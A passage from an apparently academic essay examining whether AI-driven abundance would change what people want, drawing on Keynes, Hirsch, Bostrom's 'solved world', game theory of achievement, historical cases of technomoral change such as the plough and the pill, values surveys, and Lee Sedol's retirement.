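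Keynes (1930) had drawn a similar distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He thought that we feel absolute needs whatever other people have, but feel relative needs only if satisfying them makes us superior to other people. A hungry man, for example, wants bread even if everyone else is hungry. Keynes thought that absolute needs could be met, perhaps quite soon, and that people would then prefer to spend their energies on things other than making money. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable. Someone who wants the grandest house in the street will want a grander one if a neighbour builds an extension.

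Keynes expected people to work about 15 hours a week by 2030. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his forecast "far off the mark". One explanation is that people's wants grew with their incomes, but Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the distribution of income. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off received most of the productivity gains after that. If so, many people kept working long hours because they had less of the new wealth than Keynes expected, and his prediction about their wants has not been fairly tested. High wages may also have kept people at work by increasing the pay they would give up for each hour of leisure. Working hours show what people chose but not why, so we can't use them to determine which explanation is right.

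Keynes's two classes also leave out the need to avoid falling below what others regard as decent. Adam Smith observed that a day labourer in his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Today a parent may need a smartphone for much the same reason, since her child's school assumes that she has one. The standard of decency rises as others get richer, so these needs grow even among people who have no wish to be superior to anyone.

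The economist Fred Hirsch gave a different reason to doubt that growth could satisfy everyone. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he argued that some goods, which he called positional goods, are scarce for social reasons, so a richer society can't just make more of them. Only a few people can hold the top jobs, and a quiet beach stops being quiet when everyone can afford to go there. People can want such goods without wanting to beat anyone. A beachgoer may just want quiet, but she can have it only if others stay away.

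Suppose AI systems and robots could build a comfortable house in a seaside town for the price of a bicycle. Keynes would expect most residents to lose interest in more housing once they were warm and had enough room, except for those who wanted to outdo their neighbours. Hirsch would expect them to bid against each other for the forty houses with a view of the bay, and to spend much of what they had saved on construction on the view. If van Praag's estimates carried over to housing, the residents would raise their idea of a decent house but would still be more satisfied than before. If the hedonic treadmill were complete, they would end up no more satisfied with a large house than they had been with a small one.

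In Hirsch's version, nobody has to change how they rank their wants. The residents may always have preferred a view, and they compete for it now because they have money to spare and nothing else about housing is scarce. People in a world of abundant AI might seem far more competitive than people today while still wanting the same things.

### Taking the translator away

The reader who gave up learning Korean once she had a machine translator might lose the translator after a year. Her decision to resume studying or not would be imperfect evidence of whether her wants had changed.

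| What happened during the year | Value of reading the original | Cost of studying | Value minus cost | Does she resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 10 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Her interest fell | 6 | 7 | −1 | No |
| Her Korean got worse | 10 | 11 | −1 | No |
| Her interest rose and her Korean got worse | 13 | 11 | 2 | Yes |

If she doesn't resume, either she has become less interested, which is a change in what she wants, or her Korean has got worse, which isn't. The test can also miss a change. If a year of reading Korean novels had made her more eager to read them in the original, she would resume even though studying had become harder, and an observer might conclude that she hadn't changed.

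Paying her to study wouldn't explain why she had stopped. Studying is worth −1 to her in either case, so a reward worth 2 would bring her back in both. We would learn more if a friend restored her skill with an intensive refresher course, bringing the effort of studying back down to 7, and then let her decide whether to continue. She would continue if the original were still worth 10 to her, and stop if it were worth only 6. We could also ask which version she would read if she woke up tomorrow fluent in Korean. A translation is worth 8 to her, so she would choose the original if her interest had lasted and the translation if it had not. Asking is easier than giving her the course, but people may not know what they would do.

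Even if her interest did fall to 6, she may not be like the fox. She might have read thirty translated novels and found that she likes Korean fiction less than she expected. Her preference would then have changed because of what she learned about the books, and AI would have caused the change only by making it easy for her to learn. Or she might have started to think that originals are overrated because she could no longer read them. Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation partly because the effects of learning tend to last when a person's options change back. Once she could read Korean easily again, her interest should recover if she had merely adapted, but stay at 6 if she had learned something about the novels.

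## Which goals lose their point when a machine can do the thing better?

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, worries that AI could give people what they have been striving for and leave them with no use for it. He supposes that they develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and become enormously rich. In this "solved world" they would live in what he calls a post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Bostrom doesn't argue that this will happen. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton explains in a 2024 review of the book that Bostrom uses the solved world to study what our values consist of, much as physicists use particle accelerators to study matter.

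Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In the first, shallow redundancy, machines do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. A few jobs might survive because customers insist on a human. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians. He thinks people could live well without jobs if their culture helped them enjoy art, nature, sport and conversation. He told Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, that this would mean redesigning the school curriculum from scratch.

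Deep redundancy extends to what people do outside work. A retired man might swim to keep fit, study Italian and look after his grandchildren. In a solved world, tiny robots could condition his body while he slept, an edit to his brain could enable him to speak Italian, and a machine could look after the children better than he does. Bostrom writes that a parent might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

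These changes need not happen at the same time. To implant knowledge of Italian in someone's brain, a machine would have to read up to trillions of connections, work out what they encode, and alter them without damaging the person's memories or personality. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this, so AI might put translators out of work long before it makes language lessons pointless.

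The writer Calum Chace doubts in his review that a solved world will ever arrive because, he argues, every problem people have solved so far has revealed new ones. But a particular goal could lose its point much sooner, because a machine would only have to be better at that one thing.

### What the researcher wanted

Suppose a medical researcher has spent ten years looking for a cure for her brother's disease, and an AI system finds one in an afternoon. Whether she got what she wanted depends on her goal, and she may have had several.

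She surely wanted her brother and the other patients to get well. This is an outcome goal, since it is met no matter who cures them, and the machine has met it completely. She no longer has any reason to go to the laboratory, but if the laboratory was only a means, she has lost nothing she cared about. The independence claim is most convincing for goals like this one.

She may also have wanted to find the cure herself. That goal is self-involving, meaning that she meets it only if she does the thing herself. It is now out of reach because nobody can discover what is already known. Other self-involving goals are safer. Someone who wants to climb Everest can still climb it after a machine has reached the top. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom points out that climbers already regard going up by helicopter as cheating, so a faster way up doesn't make their climb pointless.

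If she hoped to beat a rival laboratory, her goal was positional. Both laboratories lost to the machine, but if she wanted to be the best human researcher in her field, she still could be. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* predicts that people will still enjoy beating other people even where AI systems beat everyone. As Keynes suspected, abundance can't satisfy all such goals. In Greenberg's 2024 interview *The path to utopia*, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world.

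A positional goal can also lose its appeal while remaining achievable. Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which scientists understand genes and training so well that a computer can predict exactly how much any weightlifter will lift after a year of practice. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect training programme, and one of them would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Somebody would still win, but a lifter who had wanted to find out what he was capable of could look it up instead.

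The researcher also wants her brother to love her. This relational goal concerns a particular person, so a machine can't meet it by supplying a better brother. Similarly, Bostrom told Bi that if a robot replaced a mother, her relationship with her child would end, even if the robot were better at raising the child and looked exactly like her, so that nobody noticed the switch. However, AI could frustrate a relational goal by changing what the other person wants. The researcher's brother might come to prefer talking to an AI system. Greenberg told Bostrom about a woman who still brought her problems to him, although some of her friends would rather talk to AI.

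Finally, she may have wanted patients to need her. How much they need her depends on how much difference her work makes:

difference = (chance of a cure if she works on it) − (chance of a cure if she does not)

Suppose that before AI, the chance of finding a cure within ten years was 30% with a researcher's work and 20% without it, so her work added 10 percentage points. Once an AI system will almost certainly find the cure anyway, both chances are close to 100%, and her work adds almost nothing, though the patients are far better off.

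Someone who wants to cure a disease may have exactly the same preferences as she did before AI could cure it. She would most like a cure that patients owe to her, then a cure they would have had anyway, and last no cure. AI has made the second outcome nearly certain but the first impossible. She could try to make the first possible again by keeping AI away from the disease, but then patients would need her only because she had denied them something better, which is hardly what she wanted.

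Bostrom takes this loss seriously. He told Greenberg that many people are proud to support a family, or at least believe their families are better off for having them around. Some of them may care less about being needed than they think. A grandmother who says she loves being needed for babysitting may just want time with the children, which she could still have with a robot nanny in the house.

### Choosing the harder way

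The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known reason to think people could keep striving in a solved world. In his dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants to get a ball into a hole. Hurka (2022) emphasises in *How Much Are Games Like Art?* that people can understand and achieve such a goal outside the game. It would be quickest to carry the ball over and drop it in, but the rules forbid this. The golfer accepts the rules because without them she couldn't play golf.

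Suits imagines a future in which machines can grant every wish. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher John Danaher gives the example of someone who can have a house just by thinking about it. If she builds one by hand anyway, she is choosing a slow method for the sake of the activity, which makes it a game by Suits's definition. She refuses the machine's help for the same reason a golfer refuses to carry the ball to the hole. A more powerful machine would make no difference to her, because she has already ruled out easier methods.

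This is a good argument that some self-involving goals can survive any increase in AI capability. But it applies only to people who want the activity for its own sake, as people playing a game do. A man who builds a house because his family is sleeping in a tent wants shelter for them, so he should accept a house built by a machine.

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, thinks work is bad for most people most of the time and welcomes its automation. He is much more worried about automation in the rest of life, partly because it could block human achievement. People could respond by merging with machines to keep up with them, but he prefers what he calls a virtual utopia. In a related chapter, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), he recommends withdrawing from work into a world of games.

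Christopher Yorke objects that nobody can say what people in Suits's utopia would play. He argues that they would tire of noughts and crosses once they knew the winning or drawing moves, of snakes and ladders because it is all luck, and even of chess if they had endless time to study it. He also excludes games that injure players or require them to lie. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher replies that people could play each game until it bored them and then take up another. A machine's solution needn't spoil a game, since people may be unable to follow the solution.

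People tend to turn wants into needs, and Danaher suspects that once machines provided food and shelter, many people would pursue social status as urgently as their ancestors pursued food. If so, people would still strive amid abundance, but much of their striving would be competition that only some can win.

### Would a game be enough?

Suppose a machine has found the cure a medical researcher was looking for, and her colleagues hide it from her and invite her to find it herself. The work would be as hard as before and use the same skills, but most people would think less of her success because the patients are already well.

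Gwen Bradford's account of achievement gives some reason to resist this reaction. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she describes an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that culminates in a product. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) illustrates the need for competence with a lottery winner. Winning is extremely unlikely, but the winner only bought a ticket and got lucky.

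Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that the value of an achievement can't come entirely from its product, such as a cure for cancer. She thinks that the will is a characteristic human capacity, that exercising it is good in itself, and that difficult tasks require people to exercise it. On this view, the researcher's second search would still have value, because it would be as difficult as the first.

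Thomas Hurka reaches a similar conclusion in *Games and the Good*. He accepts that the goals of games are trivial and argues that this is why games are such a clear example of value that lies in a process. His co-author, John Tasioulas, denies that difficulty is enough to make success in a game worth anything. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he thinks success has value only if there is something good about playing the game, which is usually the play itself.

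Tasioulas seems right that difficulty alone can't explain why an achievement is valuable. A secretary who typed every letter with her toes would make her job much harder, but few people would think she had improved it. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) offers another solution, which is to measure difficulty by how hard others would have to work to match the result. Typing a letter with one's toes is then no great achievement, since anyone can easily type the same letter with their hands.

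This solution leaves open whether AI systems count as competitors. If they do, people in a solved world could achieve almost nothing, because a machine could easily match any result. If only people count, little has changed. Sport supports the second answer, since weightlifting is no less impressive now that forklift trucks exist.

Even if success in a game is worth as much as Bradford thinks, the researcher still doesn't get what she wanted, which was to cure people through her own work. The AI system's cure isn't her work, and the work she does in the envelope case doesn't cure anyone. Suits foresaw this kind of dissatisfaction near the end of *The Grasshopper*, where some of his utopians decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They begin to persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that scientists need to solve old problems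 again.

Most people, however, are not looking for cures. Astral Codex Ten observes that most of us aren't transforming society now and are just getting by. If Danaher is right about how bad most work is, many people would lose little by swapping it for games. But a nurse or a bus driver may want her work to matter to someone, and a game would not give her that.

### What Bostrom thinks would remain

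Bostrom is optimistic about life in a solved world. He told Greenberg that people are too quick to dismiss pleasure, which might be the most important thing such a world could offer. People could also have richer experiences, such as appreciating great beauty or understanding deep truths. And they could adopt what he calls artificial purposes, which are goals that, like a golfer's, include limits on how to achieve them.

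These goods might compensate the researcher for no longer being needed, but they would not make anyone need her. Bostrom proposes that people could still be needed for purposes that come from other people. Suppose A wants B's preferences to be satisfied, and B wants A to do something without help. A then has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for A.

People could create such preferences as gifts. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. The reviewer finds this gimmicky. It resembles a father hiding his daughter's shoes so he can help her look for them.

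Bostrom admits that his case of A and B is "a bit hokey" but thinks that subtler versions are common. Greenberg gives the example of a couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding and might be disappointed if an AI system wrote the speech, however good it was. A family that sent robots to perform its religious rituals would not be keeping up its tradition. People don't invent these wishes to make a friend or relative feel useful.

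But these preferences create a need only as long as people have them. If couples came to care only about how good the speech was, they would no longer need their friends to write it. Bostrom's best answer to the loss of purpose therefore relies on part of the independence claim, namely that people will keep wanting certain things from each other even when machines could do them better.

Bostrom also thinks people would notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these to stars, which are in the sky all day but invisible until the sun goes down. Urgent needs now obscure the quiet values, and he thinks it would make sense to care more about them once machines had met those needs.

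This might seem to contradict the normative reading of the independence claim, since it gives people a reason to change what they care about. A defender could reply that people would still rank their values in the same order, just as a woman who puts food before music can turn to music after dinner without changing her values. Bostrom seems to mean a larger change, because he says a solved world might require people to give up some values or reconsider them in a fairly fundamental way.

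The economist Robin Hanson thinks Bostrom doesn't expect nearly enough change. In his review on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people in the world Bostrom describes would not have values much like Bostrom's, which he associates with left-wing academics in rich Western countries. Other people, now or in the past, might care more about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Hanson compares futurists who overlook this to people in the Soviet Union who supposedly assumed that intelligent aliens would be communists. His argument relies on many modern values being recent, so its strength depends on why values have changed in the past.

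Hanson's list also shows that AI would frustrate some people's goals much more than others'. Someone who wanted many descendants might do very well in a solved world, while a man who wanted above all to provide for his children would find they no longer needed him to. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) adds that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and people brought up in them might have less to lose.

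Hammerton is more sympathetic, but he thinks Bostrom leaves two important questions open. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. Bostrom also disagrees with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value, which people whose efforts were entirely redundant could not do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and he develops a theory on which this can be enough for meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend the theory systematically against its rivals. If Metz is right, people in a solved world could be blissfully happy and still lack something that many of them wanted.

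### Wants that outlast their point

A goal can become impossible to achieve, as the researcher's did when nothing she could do would make the patients need her. A goal can also stay achievable but lose its reason. The retired man who swam to protect his heart can still swim after tiny robots start protecting it, but he no longer has a medical reason to. He might continue out of habit, or because he realises he likes the water.

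People may find it hard to predict which of their goals would survive. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom finds that we value many activities in large part as a means to something else, even when we consider them valuable in themselves. A gardener might believe that she gardens for its own sake. If a machine filled her kitchen with better vegetables than hers, digging might feel silly to her, and she might realise that she had cared about feeding her family all along.

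Such losses are easy to overlook under the independence claim, because it is only about what people want. Suppose a survey asked people in 2026 and again in 2046 what mattered most to them, and the most common answer both times was being useful to others. The results would seem to support the claim even if nearly everyone could be useful in 2026 and hardly anyone could in 2046. In that case, a satisfied population would have become a frustrated one, with a strong incentive to decide that being useful had never mattered much.

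## Have earlier technologies changed what societies value?

Ahn thinks people have wanted the same things for five thousand years, while Hanson thinks many modern values are recent. Earlier technologies offer a way to test these views, because many greatly expanded what people could do. Philosophers speak of technomoral change when a technology helps change moral beliefs, values or practices. This is broader than a change in wants, since people may change their practices only because they have better options, as the reader did when she stopped learning Korean.

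### Six mechanisms

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe six ways technology can change morality, usually alongside other causes such as ideology and cultural institutions.

The simplest way a technology can change what societies value is by giving people new options. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a patient's body alive after her brain had stopped working, which preserved her organs for transplant. People then had to decide whether it was acceptable to do this for the sake of the organs. Most ethicists concluded that it was, preferably with the patient's prior consent.

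A technology can also change the consequences of something people could already do. Someone who insults a stranger in person might face retaliation. Anonymous commenters online risk much less, and many of them ignore norms of politeness that they would follow in person.

Other mechanisms work through relationships. Modern transport and communications let people form new ones, so a gay teenager in a conservative village can find friends and partners in a distant city. Technology can also change what people expect of each other. Some researchers argue that washing machines and ready meals freed women to take jobs, and that people then began to expect women to work. Others argue that families came to expect cleaner clothes, much as aspiration levels rise with income, and that women ended up doing more housework. Technology can shift power, too. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American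 car salesmen often lied to customers in the showroom and pressed them to buy the same day. Salesmen became more honest once customers could compare prices online and hang up on them.

Technology can change how people perceive a situation. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that ultrasound images led parents to see a fetus as a separate being and a possible patient. The effect probably depended on what parents already believed. Someone who thought of the fetus as a child may have become more certain of that view.

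These mechanisms don't have to change what anyone wants. The car salesmen presumably wanted their commission as much as before, but lying had become a worse way to earn it. Ultrasound is a better candidate for a technology that changes what people want, because a couple might start to care about their future child months earlier.

Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher of technology, and a co-author have replied to this account that the change happens through concepts. For example, people had to decide what "dead" meant before they could say whether removing the organs of a patient on a ventilator would kill her, and the machine prompted a new definition based on the brain. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, add that people may be unsure for a time which values apply, or may lack a concept that fits their situation. During that time they may have neither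 their old ranking nor a new one.

Changing concepts also make it harder to compare values across time. A doctor in 1950 and a doctor today might both say it is wrong to take a heart from a living patient, but disagree about which patients are alive. But *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* warns against assuming that everyone shared one concept until a technology disrupted it.

### Duels, contraceptives and meat

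In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) examine four cases in which technology may have helped transform a society's morality. They rely on existing historical research and do not claim to discover new causes.

Aristocrats in early modern Europe fought duels to defend their honour. Until the eighteenth century they mostly used swords, which few other people owned or knew how to handle. Pistols needed less training, so businessmen and tradesmen could duel too. Hopster and colleagues suggest that this made duelling less attractive to aristocrats, who had valued it partly because it was exclusive. In Britain the practice had died out by the middle of the nineteenth century.

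The evidence that pistols caused duelling to decline is weak. The historian Robert Shoemaker compared London duels from 1660–1724 with those from 1775–1800. The share of duellists who were not gentlemen had grown, but the vast majority were still gentlemen. He thinks duelling declined because people came to expect gentlemen to be gentler and to control their emotions, and because a man could now defend his reputation in court or in a newspaper. Even if pistols played a part, aristocrats may have wanted honour as much as ever and given up duelling because it no longer brought them any.

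Contraceptives made it possible to have sex with little risk of pregnancy. About 30 million people used them in the early 1960s, when the pill became available, and about 900 million did by the mid-1990s. The share of Americans who thought sex before marriage was "not wrong at all" also rose, from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s. Nickel and colleagues describe this as a shift from chastity and fidelity to privacy and autonomy in public discussion of sex.

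Some of the change in behaviour does not require a change in what people want. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut a couple's annual risk of an unwanted pregnancy from 85% or more to less than 5%. Suppose an unmarried woman values a year of a sexual relationship at 5 and an unwanted pregnancy at −20. At a risk of 85%, the expected loss from pregnancy is 17, so the relationship is worth −12 to her. At 5%, the expected loss is 1, and the relationship is worth 4. Her preferences are the same at both levels of risk, but she would accept the relationship only at the lower one.

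This calculation doesn't explain why she would stop disapproving of her neighbours. People may have condemned sex before marriage mainly because it produced children whom nobody could support. If so, by Hume's test, their disapproval should fade once contraception works. But many people valued chastity for its own sake, and if their grandchildren do not, a more basic value has changed. Contraception also had unplanned effects. The economist Marina Adshade argues that as more unmarried people had sex, more had children because they used no contraception or it failed, and that this reduced the stigma of having a child outside marriage.

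It is hard to establish how much of this the pill caused. The survey figures begin about a decade after it arrived, so they don't cover earlier attitudes. Sexual norms had already loosened in the 1920s, and women's growing employment and a more individualistic culture may also have contributed. Values also influenced the pill's development. The campaigner Margaret Sanger wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy, and her organisation helped to fund the research that produced the pill. Hopster and colleagues therefore regard contraceptives as enabling a change that people were already seeking.

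So far, technology has only partly changed attitudes to meat. Vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible, and the farms hid animals' suffering from the public. Activists then used cameras and social media to expose it. In a 2015 poll, nearly a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people, yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s.

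Hopster and colleagues think that plant-based substitutes and meat grown from cells could help to close this gap. Someone who already thinks it wrong to kill a pig for bacon, but can't bear to give up bacon, could act on her values. Someone else might have avoided the moral question because he saw no alternative to meat. If a good substitute led him to think about it, his values might change as well. This resembles the fable of the fox in reverse, since the man feels able to condemn factory farming only once he no longer depends on it. But this is a forecast, so for now it is better evidence of how a technology could change values than of whether one has.

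### The plough

The plough has the best causal evidence of the four cases. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that it had shaped ideas about women's place in society. Men and women can share farm work fairly evenly when they use hoes and digging sticks. Ploughing takes considerable strength, either to pull the plough or to control the animal pulling it, and is dangerous with small children nearby. So in plough societies men worked in the fields, women worked at home, and people came to think of this as natural.

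Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether beliefs about gender roles survived the move out of farming. They began with records of 1,265 ethnic groups from before industrialisation, most of which show whether the group used ploughs. They matched these groups to a map of the languages people speak today and combined it with population data to estimate the share of people in each country whose ancestors had used ploughs.

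They then compared countries, controlling for present income and for historical conditions such as climate, livestock and political organisation. The coefficients imply the following differences between a country where everyone's ancestors used ploughs and an otherwise similar one where nobody's did.

| Outcome | Average across countries | Estimated difference with full plough ancestry |
|---|---|---|
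| Women in the labour force, 2000 | 51% | −12 points |
| Firms with a female owner, 2003–2010 | 35% | −15 points |
| Parliamentary seats held by women, 2000 | 12% | −5 points |

The third result is clear only after controlling for income, because countries with plough ancestry tend to be richer, and richer countries tend to have more women in parliament.

Societies that already kept women at home may have been more likely to adopt the plough. To test whether the plough itself changed gender norms, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughs are more useful for some crops than for others. Wheat, barley and rye need a lot of land prepared quickly, while sorghum and millet benefit less from ploughing. Soil and climate, rather than farmers' opinions of women, determine which of these crops grow well. Where the land suited wheat, barley and rye, people were more likely to adopt the plough,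 and their descendants have less equal gender norms. This is evidence that the plough made gender norms less equal, provided that such land did not influence gender roles in some other way.

Alesina and colleagues also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among children who grew up with the same laws and job markets, those whose ancestors used ploughs had less equal views about gender, and the women among them were less likely to work. This comes close to testing whether people with similar options still want different things. Their options weren't identical, because a daughter whose parents would be ashamed of her for taking a job gives up more by taking one. But parents' disapproval less easily explains why the children's own beliefs differ.

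People kept believing that women belong at home after they left the farm, which suggests that the difficulty of ploughing was not their only reason for believing it. Alesina and colleagues think the belief persisted partly because people use such beliefs as rules of thumb, which save them from working out what is best in each new situation. Institutions can also sustain a belief. Hopster and colleagues note that plough societies were more likely to require a bride's parents to pay a dowry, which reinforced a preference for sons.

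Plough use can't explain why European countries differ from each other, because ploughs were common almost everywhere in Europe. Neighbouring countries also resemble one another for many reasons, and the economist Morgan Kelly has argued that this often leads studies of historical persistence to overstate their certainty. Alesina and colleagues partly address this by finding similar patterns within countries and even within districts. Hopster and colleagues call the effects robust but relatively small, given how many other things influence gender norms. They add that nobody knows what these societies believed before they had ploughs. The evidence therefore shows that plough societies and hoe societies came to differ, but not which of them changed.

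### Energy and security

The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society captures energy limits how many people it can support and which kinds of organisation work best, and that people tend to adopt values that suit those kinds of organisation. Foragers move often and have few possessions, so they have little use for chiefs or fortunes. Large farming societies needed people to accept orders and very unequal wealth. Industrial economies do better with mobile, educated workers. People in them mostly reject political hierarchy and inequality between men and women, but tolerate some inequality of wealth.

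The same book includes replies by Morris's critics. The classicist Richard Seaford points out that ancient Athens was both a farming society and a democracy. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from those they ought to hold, and suggests that ideology may have distorted farmers' values. This matters for the independence claim because a peasant who accepted his lord's privileges may have adapted to them, as Jayamma did to her low pay, and might have objected if he had thought that objecting could achieve anything. It is also hard to know what most farmers valued, since few of them could write.

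Surveys provide better evidence for the past fifty years. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up in material security give higher priority to self-expression, such as having a say in decisions and choosing how to live. In his original survey, people picked the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called those who picked the first two "materialists" and those who picked the last two "postmaterialists". In Western Europe in the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one overall, but the two groups were much closer in size among the young. By 2006, postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

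Inglehart's theory has two parts, and only the second conflicts with the independence claim. The first is that people give priority to whatever is scarce, which they can do without changing their preferences, like the woman who turns to music after dinner. The second is that people largely keep the priorities they formed when they were young. If so, a man who grew up during a war and his daughter who grew up in comfort may rank security and freedom differently even if they live in the same town on the same income, and their present options can't explain the difference.

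Critics have questioned whether the survey measured values at all. In experiments reported in 1999, Harold Clarke and colleagues replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with one about creating jobs, and more people then counted as materialists. When inflation was low and unemployment high, someone worried about money might not have cared about prices, and so would have had to pick a postmaterialist goal. Part of the apparent shift could therefore reflect the state of the economy.

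In 2000, Inglehart and Wayne Baker reported that values tended to change as countries developed, but that historically Protestant, Orthodox and Confucian countries remained distinct from each other. Inglehart's theory is about security, which technology affects only indirectly. If AI made a country richer but left most people afraid of losing their income, the theory would predict a move away from self-expression.

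### Ten values in many countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz offers the best-known evidence that values are stable. He argues that people in most cultures recognise ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is care for the people close to oneself, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature.

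In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average rankings of these values, using samples that included schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54. In most countries, benevolence, universalism and self-direction ranked near the top, while power, tradition and stimulation ranked near the bottom. Some of these countries were far richer and more technologically advanced than others, so the similarity counts against the idea that technology determines which values people put first. But teachers and students in different countries may have more in common with each other than with other people in their own countries, and most people are reluctant to admit that they want power.

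People who agree on such broad values can also disagree deeply about how to live. Alesina and colleagues cite a survey of 62 countries that asked whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The share who agreed ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt. Two people could both put benevolence first and still disagree about whether a kind father would encourage his daughter to become an engineer.

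In panel studies, researchers question the same people repeatedly. They mostly find that people's values are fairly stable over a few years. Taciano Milfont and colleagues, for example, followed several thousand New Zealanders for three years and found high rank-order stability, meaning that people who cared more about a value than others did at the start usually still did at the end.

This measure can miss the kind of change that a technology would cause. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate the importance of tradition at 6, 5 and 4, and a new technology lowers each rating by 3. Rank-order stability is perfect, though all three now care much less about tradition. To detect this, researchers have to look at average ratings, which usually change only a little over a few years. But even a large effect could build up too slowly for studies that short to detect if most of it came from children growing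 up with different values from their parents.

Large shocks can change what people value on average more quickly. Florencia Sortheix and colleagues compared successive surveys of young people in 16 European countries and found that after the 2008 financial crisis they cared more about security and tradition, and less about hedonism and self-direction. As with Inglehart's findings, some of this shift may be how people with unchanged preferences react to losing their jobs.

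### Reinterpreting and re-ranking

In *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024), Danaher describes two ways a value can change. People can reinterpret it, or they can change its rank among their other values. He illustrates both with AI examples that he admits are somewhat speculative. If AI replaced many workers, people who see equality as an equal chance to compete for good jobs might come to see it as an equal share of wealth. If fake images made the truth harder to find, people might care less about truth and more about loyalty to their own group.

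Much of the historical change looks like reinterpretation of existing values. Morris thinks that almost everyone cares about fairness, but that farmers and foragers disagree about what is fair. In Shoemaker's account of duelling, gentlemen still cared about honour but came to understand it differently. The sexual revolution looks more like re-ranking, with autonomy rising above chastity.

New values may also appear. In *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), van de Poel gives the example of sustainability, which became prominent from the 1980s as people tried to reconcile economic growth with protecting the environment. Schwartz could classify it under universalism, which already includes concern for nature. But a new want could go unnoticed in a category that broad, as it could in Ahn's "recognition".

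The historical record supports the independence claim fairly well if the claim is only that people will go on caring about the same broad things. If the claim is that their preference orderings will stay the same, a real change in priorities counts against it. Priorities can change a great deal even when the list of values is fixed. Danaher points out that ten values can be put in more than three million orders, and a society that put tradition first and self-direction last would have very different marriages and schools from one that did the opposite.

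However, a society's priorities may seem to change when only its members' options have changed. This could explain the apparent effects of both the pill and the financial crisis. Differences in belief among the children of immigrants are harder to explain this way, because their circumstances are similar. If the second part of Inglehart's theory is right, the same is true of differences between generations who grew up in different conditions. So if the causal reading of the independence claim covers how people rank their values, it is probably false of some earlier technologies, though the evidence is much better for the plough than for the others.

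The plough's influence on beliefs about women may have taken generations to develop, and it lasted long after most families had stopped farming. If AI changes values as slowly, interviews with people who use it today could miss the change. Adults in 2026 formed most of their values before capable AI existed, so they may keep them even if their grandchildren hold different ones.

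## Have ambitions changed where AI already outperforms people?

Chess players have lived with superhuman machines for longer than almost anyone else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Someone who learned the game at seven the following year is now about 35, and a computer has been the world's strongest player for almost all the time they have played. If people lose interest in an activity once machines surpass them, interest in chess should have fallen by now.

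Whether people's goals have changed depends on why they lose interest in an activity. Suppose three people stop studying chess after a program beats them. The first no longer cares about playing well, so a final goal has changed. The second studied only to impress his colleagues, who are now more impressed by something else, so he has dropped an instrumental goal. The third would still love to be the best player in the world but no longer believes she can be, so only her belief about success has changed.

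### Lee Sedol and the chess boom

The South Korean Go master Lee Sedol lost four of five games to Google's AlphaGo program in 2016 and retired three years later, aged 36. He explained his retirement by saying that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

Taken literally, this means Lee still wanted to be at the top but had come to believe that no amount of effort would get him there. He wanted to outrank every rival, and he counted the machine as one. A player who wanted only to be the best human could have carried on.

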